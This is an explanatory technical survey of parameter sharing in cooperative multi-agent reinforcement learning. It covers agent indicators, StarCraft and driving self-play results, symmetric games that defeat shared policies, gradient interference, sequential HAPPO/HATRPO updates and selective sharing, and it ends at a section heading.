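In Chu and Ye's tests with two agents collecting food, a shared actor with separate critics scored better than MADDPG, while sharing the critic too gave about the same score as MADDPG. When several walkers carried a package, MADDPG and the shared actor with separate critics both did well, but the version that also shared the critic did not. Chu and Ye blame the shared critic, because the walkers received different rewards and one critic had to predict all of them. A shared policy can therefore help a team even when a shared critic hurts it.

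### Why copies of one network behave differently

A policy network maps inputs to action probabilities, so agents that share one network can behave differently when their inputs differ. Suppose pursuer A stands to the west of an evader and pursuer B to the east. If the network has learned to approach the nearest evader, A moves east and B moves west, even though both use the same weights. Gupta and colleagues saw a more complex division of labour in pursuit. When more than four pursuers met, they split into teams of four, the number needed to surround an evader.

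A recurrent network also carries a summary of each agent's earlier observations from step to step, so two agents that see the same thing now may still act differently if their earlier observations differed. They may also act differently by chance, because each agent samples its own action from the policy's probabilities, but this sampling won't reliably give them complementary roles.

Some tasks need two agents in the same situation to do different things reliably. For these tasks, the training program adds an agent indicator to the observation. The usual form is a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the agent's position, so the third of eight agents gets 00100000. The first layer of the network then computes

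$$W o_i + w_i + b$$

before its nonlinearity, where *W* and *b* are common to all agents and *wᵢ* is the column of weights attached to agent *i*'s input. In a simple feed-forward network, the indicator therefore gives each agent its own offset in the first hidden layer. Later layers can turn these offsets into different behaviour.

Chu and Ye considered giving the network the single number *i*/N instead, but used one-hot vectors in their walking task. A single number puts agent 3 close to agent 4 and far from agent 8, although the numbering is usually arbitrary.

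### The proof that one policy can stand in for many

In *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) prove that one policy can represent any set of individual policies if its input includes an indicator of which agent it is controlling.

First, suppose that no two agents can receive the same observation, so each observation identifies the agent that received it. A single policy can then reproduce any set of individual policies π₁, …, π_N by identifying the agent from the observation and returning the action probabilities that agent's own policy would give.

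Second, suppose that observations do overlap, as they do in pursuit. Attach the agent's index to each observation, so that *o* becomes (*o*, *i*). Two agents that see the same thing now receive different inputs, (*o*, 1) and (*o*, 2), while the rules and rewards of the game stay the same. The first step then applies, and the single policy is

$$\pi\big(a \mid (o, i)\big) = \begin{cases} \pi_i(a \mid o) & \text{if } a \in A_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

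Since this works for any set of policies, it works for an optimal set too. (Terry and colleagues describe the condition in the first step as Ωᵢ ≠ Ωⱼ, but two different sets can still have members in common. Their proof needs the sets to have no overlap at all.)

Terry and colleagues' proof shows that a suitable function exists. They present it as a proof that indicators allow "convergence to optimal policies", but it includes no learning algorithm and gives no reason to expect that gradient steps will find the function. When two agents need different behaviour, their gradients can pull the shared weights in opposite directions and partly cancel.

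The function may also be too complex for the network. A large network can always represent it by containing N separate networks and using the indicator to choose between them, but that needs as many weights as separate policies do. A small network with one offset per agent can't represent every possible set of N policies. In practice, sharing relies on the agents' policies having much in common.

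### Unequal observations and actions

A standard network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so agents with different sensors or abilities can't all use it directly. Terry and colleagues solve this with padding. If one agent observes 147 numbers and another 100, the program adds 47 zeros to the shorter observation.

The network could have one output for every action that any agent can take. Three agents with five, four and six actions, none in common, would need 15 outputs. Terry and colleagues prefer to use only as many outputs as the largest action set needs, which is six here. An agent with four actions uses the first four outputs and ignores the others. The probabilities of those four actions must add up to 1, so a program would typically rescale them or block the invalid actions before computing the probabilities.

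The drawback of sharing one network is that the same input or output can mean different things for different agents. The third output may mean "turn left" for one agent and "pick up" for another, and the tenth input may be a distance for one and a speed for the other. The network can distinguish these meanings only if the observation or the indicator identifies the agent's type.

Terry and colleagues tested these ideas on five games with image observations, using PPO with shared parameters. They marked the type of agent in different ways, for example by adding an all-black or all-white layer to the image, or an inverted copy of the image. In Prospector, where prospectors dig up gold and bankers deposit it, the two types have different observations and actions. The three best runs all used the black or white layer and scored between 29 and 40, while no other method scored above 12.2. In Entombed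 Cooperative, which has two identical agents, six of the ten best runs did not mark the agents.

Terry and colleagues conclude that results depend heavily on how the network receives the indicator. Their comparison is suggestive at best, because an automatic search chose the indicator together with the learning rate, batch size and other settings. Those other settings may explain some of the gap in Prospector. The experiment shows that padding and an indicator can work for unlike agents, but it includes no separate policies for comparison.

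### Pursuers, food collectors and walkers

Gupta and colleagues tested shared policies on pursuit and two other tasks. Like separate policies, a shared policy outperformed the joint controller on all three, though the difference between the recurrent versions was not statistically significant in the food-collecting task. They judged parameter sharing more scalable than either separate policies or a joint controller.

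They also compared PS-TRPO with a planning method that was given the rules of the game, using a very small version of pursuit. Two pursuers had to reach the cell of a single evader on a 5 by 5 grid, which gives 25³ = 15,625 states. The planner improved one agent's policy at a time while holding the other's fixed. PS-TRPO earned an average reward of 9.36 and the planner 9.29, a difference well within the margin of error. Sharing a policy therefore did not measurably reduce the reward on a problem small enough for planning.

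The second task, waterworld, replaces the grid with continuous movement. Sixteen agents collect food and avoid poison, and at least eight must work together to capture a piece of food. Each agent has 30 distance sensors and receives an observation of 212 numbers. It earns 10 for food and loses 1 for touching poison. A policy that used only the current observation did better than a recurrent one, probably because recurrent networks are harder to train on such large inputs.

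Memory helped greatly in the third task, multi-walker, in which three two-legged robots carry a long package across rough ground. Each walker controls the torque at four joints and observes the terrain, its neighbours and the package through 32 noisy numbers. The walkers receive a reward for moving the package forward and a penalty of 100 for dropping it.

In the larger game with 200 pursuers, each pursuer saw a 21 by 21 window with four layers, or 1,764 numbers. A fully connected network performed poorly, so Gupta and colleagues used the convolutional one, which can recognise the same local pattern anywhere in its window. Performance therefore depended on the design of the shared network as well as on sharing. The task was also easier than its size suggests, because each catch needed only 16 pursuers.

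In multi-walker, by contrast, every walker has to help balance the package. Gupta and colleagues trained teams of up to ten walkers and found that the shared policy's returns fell as the team grew. They attribute this partly to the task getting harder, because each added walker can also stumble.

A shared policy can in principle control more agents than it trained with, since each new agent only needs another copy of it. However, policies trained with a few walkers often failed with more. In a large team, a walker has to cope with package movements that it did not encounter in a small one. If the policy uses a one-hot indicator, the weights for the extra agents' inputs are also untrained.

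Gupta and colleagues therefore used a curriculum, a sequence of tasks of increasing difficulty, with teams of two to ten walkers. The program trains mostly on one team size, at first two walkers, and sometimes samples the others. If there is one task per team size, it picks the main task 9 times in 17 on average and each of the other eight once in 17. When the policy's reward on the main task passes a threshold, the next team size becomes the main task. Training stops when the policy passes the threshold on every task.

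The resulting policy did better than policies trained on a single team size. It had also trained on more episodes, so the comparison was not quite fair, but Gupta and colleagues reply that the other policies had already stopped improving at a lower level of performance.

Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a steeper decline with a different algorithm. The agents, in teams of 2 to 288, shared one action-value network with a one-hot indicator and had to reach a single goal on a grid. Small teams on small, sparse grids learned to coordinate, but the success rate dropped towards zero as the grids became larger or more crowded.

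Part of this decline comes from the measure, because a run counts as a success only if every agent arrives. If each of 288 agents arrived 99% of the time, independently of the others, all of them would arrive in about 6% of runs.

Yamaguchi also removed the indicator. Learning became more stable, but the coordinated regime disappeared. Yamaguchi goes too far in concluding that without an indicator the agents no longer face a changing environment, since each update to the shared network still changes what every agent does. But the result suggests that the indicator affected learning even though all agents had the same goal.

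### Shared against separate networks in StarCraft

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, and the team fights units controlled by the computer. By 2022, Yu and colleagues had compared two versions of MAPPO, one with shared networks and one in which every agent had its own policy and critic. The table shows the percentage of battles each version won on the ten maps they tested, ordered by the gap between the two versions.

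| Map | Agents | Shared networks | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMM2 | 10 | 90.6 | 13.0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 | 88.3 | 11.4 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8 | 84.4 | 37.8 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 | 89.1 | 44.4 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 | 96.9 | 78.4 |
| corridor | 6 | 100.0 | 82.2 |
| 3s5z | 8 | 96.9 | 80.4 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 | 100.0 | 93.8 |
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 100.0 | 99.1 |
| 2s3z | 5 | 100.0 | 99.1 |

Parameter sharing did better on every map, by margins ranging from less than one percentage point to almost 78. Most of the large gaps are far too big to be noise. The exception is 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where the shared version's results had a standard deviation of 34 points across the six random seeds.

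Across the ten maps, team size correlates only weakly with the gap (about 0.2). Nine separate networks won almost all their battles on 1c3s5z, while five won fewer than half on 5m_vs_6m.

Map difficulty is a better predictor of the gap. The four maps with the largest gaps are also the four on which the shared version won less than 95% of the time. On easy maps both versions win close to 100% of the time, so the gap can only be small. If separate networks learn more slowly, they may still have time to master an easy map but not a hard one.

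Separate networks may learn more slowly because each gets less data per update. Yu and colleagues note that sharing combines all agents' data, so the batch grows with the team. On MMM2, a shared network trains on ten times as many transitions per update as each separate network. In other experiments, they found that MAPPO performs poorly when its batch is below a critical size, and separate networks may have fallen below that size on the hard maps. This explanation would also fit the more recent result from *SocialJax*, where separate networks had plenty of data per update and kept pace with a shared one.

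Similarity between the units probably also matters. On 6h_vs_8z, all six agents control the same type of unit, so each can learn from the others' experience. MMM2 mixes three types, but seven of its ten units are marines. Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because the five units on 5m_vs_6m are also identical and the gap there is much smaller than on 6h_vs_8z.

The experiment can't separate these explanations. The separate version also splits the critic, so poorly trained critics may have caused some of the losses. The settings may also favour sharing, since Yu and colleagues tuned MAPPO for their main experiments, which used shared networks on these maps. A cleaner test would keep one shared critic and give each separate policy as much data per update as the shared policy receives. If the gap disappeared, the advantage of sharing would come mostly from the extra data.

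### Millions of simulated drivers

The largest systems with one shared policy now come from research on self-driving cars, where researchers usually call parameter sharing "self-play". *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines self-play as training in which each agent samples its actions from a shared, decentralised policy.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple. It runs 38,400 worlds in parallel with up to 150 road users in each, so one policy can control up to 5.76 million agents at once. The network has about six million parameters and chooses every agent's action in a single batched pass. A full training run covers more than a trillion transitions and 1.6 billion kilometres of driving, and takes under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs.

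The same network controls cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Each agent receives a description of itself rather than an arbitrary index: its size, how it responds to the controls, and how much weight its reward gives to goals such as comfort or stopping at red lights. The program draws these values at random during training. As a result, a narrow vehicle squeezes past an obstacle where a wide one does not, and an agent with a low penalty for running red lights runs them more often.

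Such a description works better than a one-hot index for new agents. If only 150 agents took part in training, the network's weights for index 151 would be untrained, but a car of a new length lies between lengths used in training. Agents can't see one another's reward weights, so each must also learn to handle drivers whose style it doesn't know.

The policy, trained without any human driving data, set records on three driving benchmarks. In a simulation where the only road users were copies of the policy set to drive safely, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents.

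Memory would not have ruled out separate policies. At 16 bytes per parameter, 150 networks of this size need 14.4 GB, which fits on one modern graphics processor.

The data would have been a greater problem. A trillion transitions split among 150 policies is about 6.7 billion each. In one of Gigaflow's tests, several lanes of traffic had to merge into one. After 5 billion transitions, cars in the leftmost lane usually failed to merge, and after 10 billion they still merged unreliably. After 100 billion, all cars merged reliably. A separate policy that learned at the same rate per transition would still be unable to merge reliably at the end of the run. Giving each policy a trillion transitions would take the same machine about four years.

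Pooling a trillion transitions still helps less than you might expect, because most of them show ordinary driving. Gigaflow discards samples whose advantage is close to zero, up to 80% of the total, and trains on the rest.

Other groups have since trained shared driving policies on a smaller scale. In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for cars, cyclists and pedestrians from simulated camera images, whereas Gigaflow gives its agents exact positions and speeds. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) reports training runs of about nine hours on a single small graphics processor, using the open-source driving simulator PufferDrive.

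| | Agents in one scene | Agents at once | Transitions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | Up to 150 | Up to 5.76 million | Over 1 trillion |
| Pictura | Up to 120 | 20,480 | 50 billion |
| PufferDrive runs | 32 | 9,600 | 1.5 billion |

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured a newer version of PufferDrive at 390,000 steps a second on one consumer graphics card. On a card with 16 GB of memory, they added traffic scenes until they reached 1,024 agents.

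In all these systems, only dozens or low hundreds of agents interact with one another. The much larger totals come from parallel copies of the simulation. Each driver also pursues its own reward, so the results are better evidence of how well a shared policy scales than of how well it learns teamwork.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach with PufferDrive did not match Gigaflow's performance. *SHRED* (2026) criticises Gigaflow for using the same physical model for pedestrians and cyclists as for cars, and for giving them goals in the same way. SHRED gives each type of road user its own dynamics, rewards and goals. One network can control both a pedestrian and a truck, but this is easier in Gigaflow partly because its pedestrians move rather like small cars.

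## When does a single shared policy fail?

A shared policy can fail for two reasons. In some tasks, no setting of the network's weights makes the team behave well, so more training can't help, though an extra input is often enough to fix the problem. In others, good weights exist but training doesn't find them, and the remedy may be more networks or a different way of updating them.

### Games that identical copies can't win

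In *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe a game for an even number of agents. Each agent picks 0 or 1 once. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all pick 0 and the second half all pick 1, or the other way round, and nothing otherwise. With separate policies, the team can win every round because each agent only has to repeat its own choice.

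Now suppose that all agents share one policy, which picks 0 with probability θ. Each of the two winning joint actions contains *n*/2 zeros and *n*/2 ones, so the expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = 2\,\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2} = 2\,\big[\theta(1-\theta)\big]^{n/2}$$

The product θ(1 − θ) is largest at θ = 0.5, where it equals 1/4. The best shared policy therefore earns

$$J^*_{\text{share}} = 2 \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{n/2} = \frac{2}{2^n}$$

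while separate policies earn 1. With two agents, the shared policy gets 50% of the optimum. With four agents it gets 12.5%, and with ten it gets 0.2%, or one win in 512 rounds. At θ = 0.5 the agents are tossing coins, so the best shared policy is no better than random play.

The loss is this large because the reward depends on which agents pick 0. If any even split earned the reward, agents choosing by coin toss would succeed in 25% of rounds with ten agents and about 6% with 200.

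In *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) analyse the two-agent case, which they call the XOR game. The team earns 1 if the agents pick different actions and 0 if they pick the same one. A shared policy that picks one of the actions with probability θ earns 2θ(1 − θ) on average, which is at most 0.5. Fu and colleagues prove that the policy gradient can find an optimal solution when the agents have separate policies.

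The gradients show why. If the agents pick 0 with probabilities θ₁ and θ₂, the expected reward and agent 1's gradient are

$$J = \theta_1(1-\theta_2) + (1-\theta_1)\theta_2, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_1} = 1 - 2\theta_2$$

With separate policies, when agent 2 leans towards 0, agent 1's gradient pushes agent 1 towards 1, which pushes agent 2 further towards 0. A small random difference grows until the agents settle on different actions. With a shared policy, both agents lean the same way, and the gradient, 2 − 4θ, pushes θ back to 0.5.

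### Giving the copies a way to differ

These results hold only if all agents receive the same input. Terry and colleagues proved that a shared network with an agent indicator can represent any set of individual policies. In Kuba and colleagues' game, this network can output 0 for agents 1 to *n*/2 and 1 for the rest, which wins every round. Kuba and colleagues present their proposition as a result about parameter sharing, but it applies only to sharing without an indicator or any other difference in input.

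Fu and colleagues tested the indicator in Bridge, a game in which two agents start in opposite corners of a grid and have to swap places. The only route is a narrow bridge, so one agent must wait while the other crosses. A shared policy scored −0.64 without the indicator and −0.48 with it. Separate policies also scored −0.48, which is the optimum.

Differences in what the agents observe can serve the same purpose. In the simulated economy of *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, all agents share one network, but each observes its own productivity.

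Such differences aren't always enough, though. StarCraft units stand in different places and so have different observations, yet when Fu and colleagues removed the indicator on the map 5m_vs_6m, the shared policy's win rate fell from 89% to 35%, below the 44% that separate policies achieved. On MMM2, which has three types of unit, removing the indicator made almost no difference.

Agents can also break the symmetry by acting in sequence. In the XOR game, the first agent picks an action at random, and the second sees the choice and picks the other action. The joint policy is then

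$$\pi(a_1, a_2) = \pi(a_1)\,\pi(a_2 \mid a_1)$$

instead of a product of two independent policies. Both agents can still use the same network if it accepts earlier actions as input.

Fu and colleagues compared shared and separate policies in a game where four agents must pick four different actions. Of the 256 joint actions, 24 win, so the best shared policy that can't tell the agents apart wins 9% of the time. Agents that acted in sequence learned to use all 24 winning combinations, while separate policies always settled on one. However, agents that act in sequence must keep telling each other their actions after training, which breaks the rule that each acts only on its own observations. Fu and colleagues also found that they learn more slowly, particularly in large teams.

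Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Context-Aware Bayesian Network Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that when all agents see the full state, a team can play optimally without seeing each other's actions, because there is always an optimal plan in which each agent has one fixed action per state. Gradient ascent on independent policies may not find that plan. It can stop at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve the team's return by changing its policy alone, even if a better joint policy exists. Chen and Zhang prove that agents do reach an optimum when each sees the actions of all agents that chose before it, but the proof requires strong assumptions, such as that every combination of state and earlier actions keeps occurring.

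### Agents that can't see their own colour

An indicator makes a solution possible, but training still has to find it. Christianos and colleagues tested this with blind-particle spread, the task in which each agent must reach the landmark of its own colour but cannot see that colour. They kept the team at ten agents and varied the number of colours from one to eight.

The task is easy with separate networks, because each network only has to learn the way to one landmark and the reward at every step depends on whether the agent is getting closer. A shared network without an agent indicator can't direct each agent to its own landmark, so all the agents move to a compromise position between the landmarks.

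A shared network with an indicator has all the information it needs, yet its performance fell sharply with as few as three colours. To check whether the network was too small, Christianos and colleagues widened it to about 18,000 parameters per colour, or about 144,000 for eight colours. The larger network also failed to learn the task.

They conclude that the problem is interference, in which updating the shared weights for one agent damages what the network has learned for others. They infer this from the larger network's failure. The experiment didn't measure the agents' gradients, and poorly chosen training settings could also make a large network fail.

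Christianos and colleagues' full results are more mixed. The table shows the team's best average return in testing, where higher is better. Returns in the landmark tasks are negative.

| Task | Agents | Separate policies | Shared, no indicator | Shared, with indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, 3 colours | 15 | −190 | −612 | −221 |
| Landmarks, 5 colours | 30 | −401 | −1,438 | −547 |
| Landmarks, 5 colours, unequal groups | 30 | −388 | −1,339 | −722 |
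| Landmarks, 5 colours, different observations | 30 | −398 | −1,423 | −948 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 2.93 | 0.57 | 2.42 |
| Warehouse | 8 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 10.35 |
| Warehouse | 16 | 0.33 | 1.03 | 21.30 |
| Foraging | 12 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| StarCraft, MMM2 | 10 | 72.3 | 128.8 | 168.4 |

In the landmark tasks, the indicator helped a lot but never did as well as separate networks. With three colours, it closed 93% of the gap between a shared network without an indicator and separate networks. With five colours it closed 86%, and when each colour group also had different observations it closed only 46%.

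Unequal groups also made the indicator less effective. Three of the five colours had only two agents each, while the largest group had 15. If training sums all agents' gradients, a colour with two agents out of 30 has little influence on the shared weights. This may be why the shared network did worse here, while separate networks did about as well as before.

The warehouse task gave the opposite result. Robots have to fetch shelves, see only the 3 by 3 square around them, and earn a reward only when they deliver a requested shelf of their own colour. With 16 robots, separate policies scored 0.33 and the shared policy with an indicator scored 21.30. Christianos and colleagues attribute the gap to how rarely robots earn rewards. A robot with its own network learns nothing until it makes a delivery itself, whereas a shared network improves with any robot's delivery. However, the shared policy's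 score varied widely across runs, with a standard deviation of 15.13.

The warehouse robots also differed in colour and available actions, but in the larger warehouses the benefit of pooled experience outweighed any interference. Differences between agents therefore don't always make sharing a bad choice. In the landmark task, each agent gets plenty of feedback on its own, so sharing adds little.

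On MMM2, even a shared network without agent IDs beat separate networks. Christianos and colleagues suggest that the units there need to behave alike, for instance by attacking the same enemy, and that sharing may help the agents learn from a single team reward.

### How agents' updates interfere

A short calculation makes the idea of interference precise. Let Jᵢ be agent *i*'s expected return and gᵢ its gradient with respect to the shared weights. If the program takes a small step of size η along the sum of all the gradients, agent *i*'s return changes by approximately

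$$\Delta J_i \approx \eta\, g_i \cdot \sum_j g_j = \eta \left( \|g_i\|^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} g_i \cdot g_j \right)$$

The first term is the improvement from the agent's own gradient and is never negative. The second is the effect of the other agents' gradients, which is positive when the agents need similar changes to the weights and negative when they need opposite ones.

Suppose two agents share a network with only two weights, and their gradients are g₁ = (3, 1) and g₂ = (−2, 1). A step along its own gradient would gain agent 1 10η and agent 2 5η. But the gradients' inner product is −5, so a shared step along g₁ + g₂ gains agent 1 only 5η and agent 2 nothing. The team's total return still rises, so someone watching only the total would not notice that agent 2 had stopped learning.

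Sharing can slow learning even when the agents' gradients don't conflict. Suppose M agents have gradients of equal length at right angles to one another. The cosine of the angle between the summed gradient and each agent's own gradient is then 1/√M. If the program limits the length of each step, an agent in a group of four makes half the progress it would make by following its own gradient, and an agent in a group of 100 makes a tenth.

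*Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) calls this gradient dilution and reports it for a single policy trained on the successive phases of one task. Fewer than 2% of the phases had a gradient that opposed the shared update, while alignment fell roughly as 1/√M. The result shows that a shared network can struggle without much direct conflict between gradients, though phases of a task are not the same as agents. Christianos and colleagues' experiment can't separate dilution from conflict.

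Tessera and colleagues find that the usual practice of attaching the agent indicator to the observation makes interference much worse. The network then has to learn different behaviour from a small change in its input.

Exploration may make a shared policy more likely to fail. According to *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cooperation frequently breaks down while the agents explore. Every agent's random actions then affect the weights they all share.

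### Updating separate policies one after another

Separate policies stop agents from interfering with each other inside a shared network, but their updates can still conflict. Kuba and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that each choose a number and earn the product of the two. Each agent draws its number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and learns only the mean. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is about −0.06.

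Agent 1 raises its mean because agent 2's number is usually positive, and agent 2 lowers its mean because agent 1's number is usually negative. The limit in the example (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.5) lets each mean move by 1, so they end at 0.75 and −0.75. The expected reward is now −0.56, much worse than before, even though each change would have helped on its own.

If the agents update in turn, agent 1 again moves to 0.75. Agent 2 takes that change into account and moves up, to 1.25, which brings the expected reward to 0.94.

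Kuba and colleagues built two algorithms on this idea, heterogeneous-agent TRPO (HATRPO) and heterogeneous-agent PPO (HAPPO). Both rest on a formula that splits the advantage of a joint action into one part per agent:

$$A(s, a_1, \ldots, a_n) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} A_m(s, a_1, \ldots, a_{m-1}, a_m)$$

Here Aₘ is the extra return from agent *m*'s action, given the actions of the agents before it and averaged over what the later agents might do. The formula holds for any cooperative game and any order of agents, because each term is the difference between successive expected returns and the intermediate values cancel.

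Suppose two pursuers, A and B, earn their team 10 if both step in to catch an evader and nothing otherwise, and each currently steps in half the time. The expected reward is 2.5. If A steps in, it rises by 2.5 to 5, and if B then steps in too, it rises by another 5 to 10. These increases are A's and B's parts of the advantage of both stepping in, which is 7.5 in total.

The improvement guarantee follows from this split. For old policies π and new policies π̄, Kuba and colleagues prove that

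$$J(\bar\pi) \ge J(\pi) + \sum_{m=1}^{n} \Big[ L_m - C\, D_{KL}^{\max}(\pi_m, \bar\pi_m) \Big]$$

Lₘ is the expected value of agent *m*'s part of the advantage when agent *m* and the agents before it use their new policies. The subtracted term penalises changes to agent *m*'s policy, based on the largest divergence between the old and new policies in any state. Each agent in turn picks the new policy that maximises its bracket. An agent can always leave its policy unchanged, which makes its bracket zero, so the sum is never negative and the team's return never falls.

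If the order of the agents is random, the policies also approach Nash equilibria, but an equilibrium isn't necessarily the best solution. If a team earns 1 when both agents pick 0 and 2 when both pick 1, two agents that always pick 0 are at an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone.

The guarantee also requires exact advantages and a very large penalty. The constant is

$$C = \frac{4\gamma \max |A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

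With γ = 0.99, the penalty coefficient is 39,600 times the largest advantage, which would allow only tiny policy updates. HATRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a limit on the average divergence, and HAPPO uses PPO's clipping. Both estimate advantages from samples, so in practice the return can fall.

In each round, the agents play with their current policies, and one critic that sees the global state estimates the advantages. The program then updates the agents one at a time in random order. After updating the first agent, it multiplies each advantage by the ratio of that agent's new probability to its old probability for the action it took. It repeats this after each agent's update, so the updates can't run in parallel.

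### Do HAPPO and HATRPO beat a shared policy?

In 2021, Kuba and colleagues reported that HAPPO and HATRPO beat the shared-policy methods IPPO and MAPPO, as well as MADDPG, in every Multi-Agent MuJoCo task they tested. The gap grew with the number of agents in these tasks, which split a simulated robot's body among several agents, for example one per leg. On three StarCraft maps, all the compared methods reached a 100% win rate, and Kuba and colleagues concluded that sharing is sufficient there.

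Further tests suggest that both the separate policies and the way the agents update mattered. A version of HATRPO with shared parameters did worse than the original, especially with six agents, but still beat MAPPO. HATRPO also beat MAPPO and IPPO when those methods used separate policies.

*Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (Nasiri and Rezghi, 2023) keeps the sequential updates but changes how each agent limits its step. It reports better results than HAPPO and HATRPO on both benchmarks.

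Independent tests have been less favourable. *Unreal-MAP* (2025), which presents a platform for multi-agent tasks built on a video-game engine, compared the algorithms on four tasks with different kinds of agents. HAPPO did worse than MAPPO on all four, and actor-critic methods did better with parameter sharing than without it. MAPPO also had a large lead in a task with 100 very different agents. HATRPO needed so much computation with 100 agents that it froze, though it did better than expected on one hard task with a smaller team.

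Le and Ta (2026), in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, identify one reason HAPPO can struggle in large teams. HAPPO multiplies the last agent's advantages by one probability ratio for each earlier agent. If many agents have become more likely to take the same actions, the product can be very large. In a simple voting game, Le and Ta prove that the product for the *m*th agent averages at least 1.5^(*m*−1)/2 under the new policies, which is 328 for the seventeenth agent. When they trained HAPPO on a simulated humanoid with 17 agents, the variance of the advantage estimates reached about a million.

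Their remedy is to cap the product at 1. Le and Ta compared the original and capped algorithms with MAPPO, giving each agent its own policy in every case. Capped HAPPO did best overall on nine MuJoCo tasks, and the cap improved HATRPO on all nine, to a level comparable with MAPPO. On the StarCraft map 27m_vs_30m, which has 27 agents, the original HAPPO was unstable and MAPPO did slightly better than capped HAPPO. But high variance didn't always hurt, and Le and Ta describe exponential growth as the worst case.

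Sequential updates also work poorly with a shared network. When one agent updates shared weights, it changes the policies of agents that haven't updated yet, so the program's record of their old policies no longer matches the network. In StarCraft tests, *Improving monotonic optimization in heterogeneous multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) found that HAPPO with full or partial sharing learned faster at first but never reached high win rates. Le and Ta also saw instability when HAPPO shared its parameters, and some runs on MMM2 didn't converge.

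### When separate policies still do better

Separate policies remain competitive in some settings. In six short football scenarios, Fu and colleagues compared them with a shared policy that takes an agent indicator as input. Separate policies had clearly higher win rates in three scenarios, including 92% against 80% in an easy counter-attack. Results were almost equal in two others, and the shared policy was ahead at corner kicks, 27% to 22%. Fu and colleagues recommend always including the agent's identity in the policy's input, and trying separate policies if the team is small.

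*IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) compared PPO with separate policies and PPO with a shared policy on HeMAC, a task for a team of different kinds of agents. The separate policies improved steadily over three million steps, while the shared policy struggled to improve. All scores varied greatly from game to game, but the learning curves were clearly better with separate policies.

The effect of parameter sharing can vary between benchmarks. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested MAPPO with and without sharing on two tasks from each of three benchmarks. Sharing was critical in StarCraft, had a mild effect in simple particle tasks, and gave no benefit in Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where the agents control very different joints.

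That comparison included the StarCraft map 2s3z, on which separate networks won 99% of battles in experiments by Fu and colleagues. Separate policies can therefore succeed even on a map where sharing was critical in another experiment. The results may differ because the experiments used different settings or amounts of training, so a result on one benchmark is weak evidence about sharing in general unless both the shared and separate policies had enough data to learn.

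## Can agents share part of a network and still specialise?

Many designs lie between one network for the whole team and one network per agent. They differ in which parameters the agents share and in whether those parameters are chosen by an engineer, at random or through training.

### Grouping similar agents

Selective parameter sharing (SePS), a method from Christianos and colleagues, uses data to group agents before reinforcement learning starts, then trains one policy per group. An engineer who already knew the agents' roles, such as cooks and waiters in a restaurant, could group them by hand.

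All agents first act at random, and the program stores their observations, actions and rewards. It then trains two networks together, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder receives only an agent's index and turns it into a code of five numbers, with some random noise. The decoder receives this code and the agent's current observation and action, and predicts the agent's next observation and reward.

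The decoder gets the observation and action directly, so the code is useful only for what differs between agents. In the coloured-landmark task, for example, two agents that make the same move from the same place earn different rewards if their colours differ. The decoder can predict those rewards only if the code reflects the colour, so agents of the same colour end up with similar codes.

Finally, k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sorts the codes into a number of groups set in advance. Christianos and colleagues found that a statistical index of how well the clusters separate reliably gave the same groups an expert would choose. In a warehouse test with nine robots of three colours, too many groups did little harm but too few lowered returns. With a single group, SePS is the same as full sharing.

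### Thirty agents of three types

Suppose 30 agents come in three types of ten, and one policy has 18,000 parameters. The table compares the training memory needed, at 16 bytes per parameter. The last row gives the average returns that Christianos and colleagues measured on the landmark task with this mix of agents. They tuned the network sizes, so their parameter counts may have differed from the ones assumed here.

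| | One shared policy | Three group policies | 30 separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy parameters | 18,000 | 54,000 | 540,000 |
| Training memory | 0.3 MB | 0.9 MB | 8.6 MB |
| Transitions per policy in 1,000 environment steps | 30,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Return | −444 with an indicator, −1,301 without | −370 | −385 |

Grouping uses a tenth as many parameters as separate policies and gives each policy ten times as much data. The extra data made little difference here, since the gap between −370 and −385 is well within the variation between runs.

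Grouping helped far more in the warehouse task, where rewards are rare. With 16 robots in two groups of eight, SePS scored 32.3, while one policy with an indicator scored 21.3. Each robot could learn from the deliveries of seven others with the same job, without interference from robots with a different job.

### Regrouping during training

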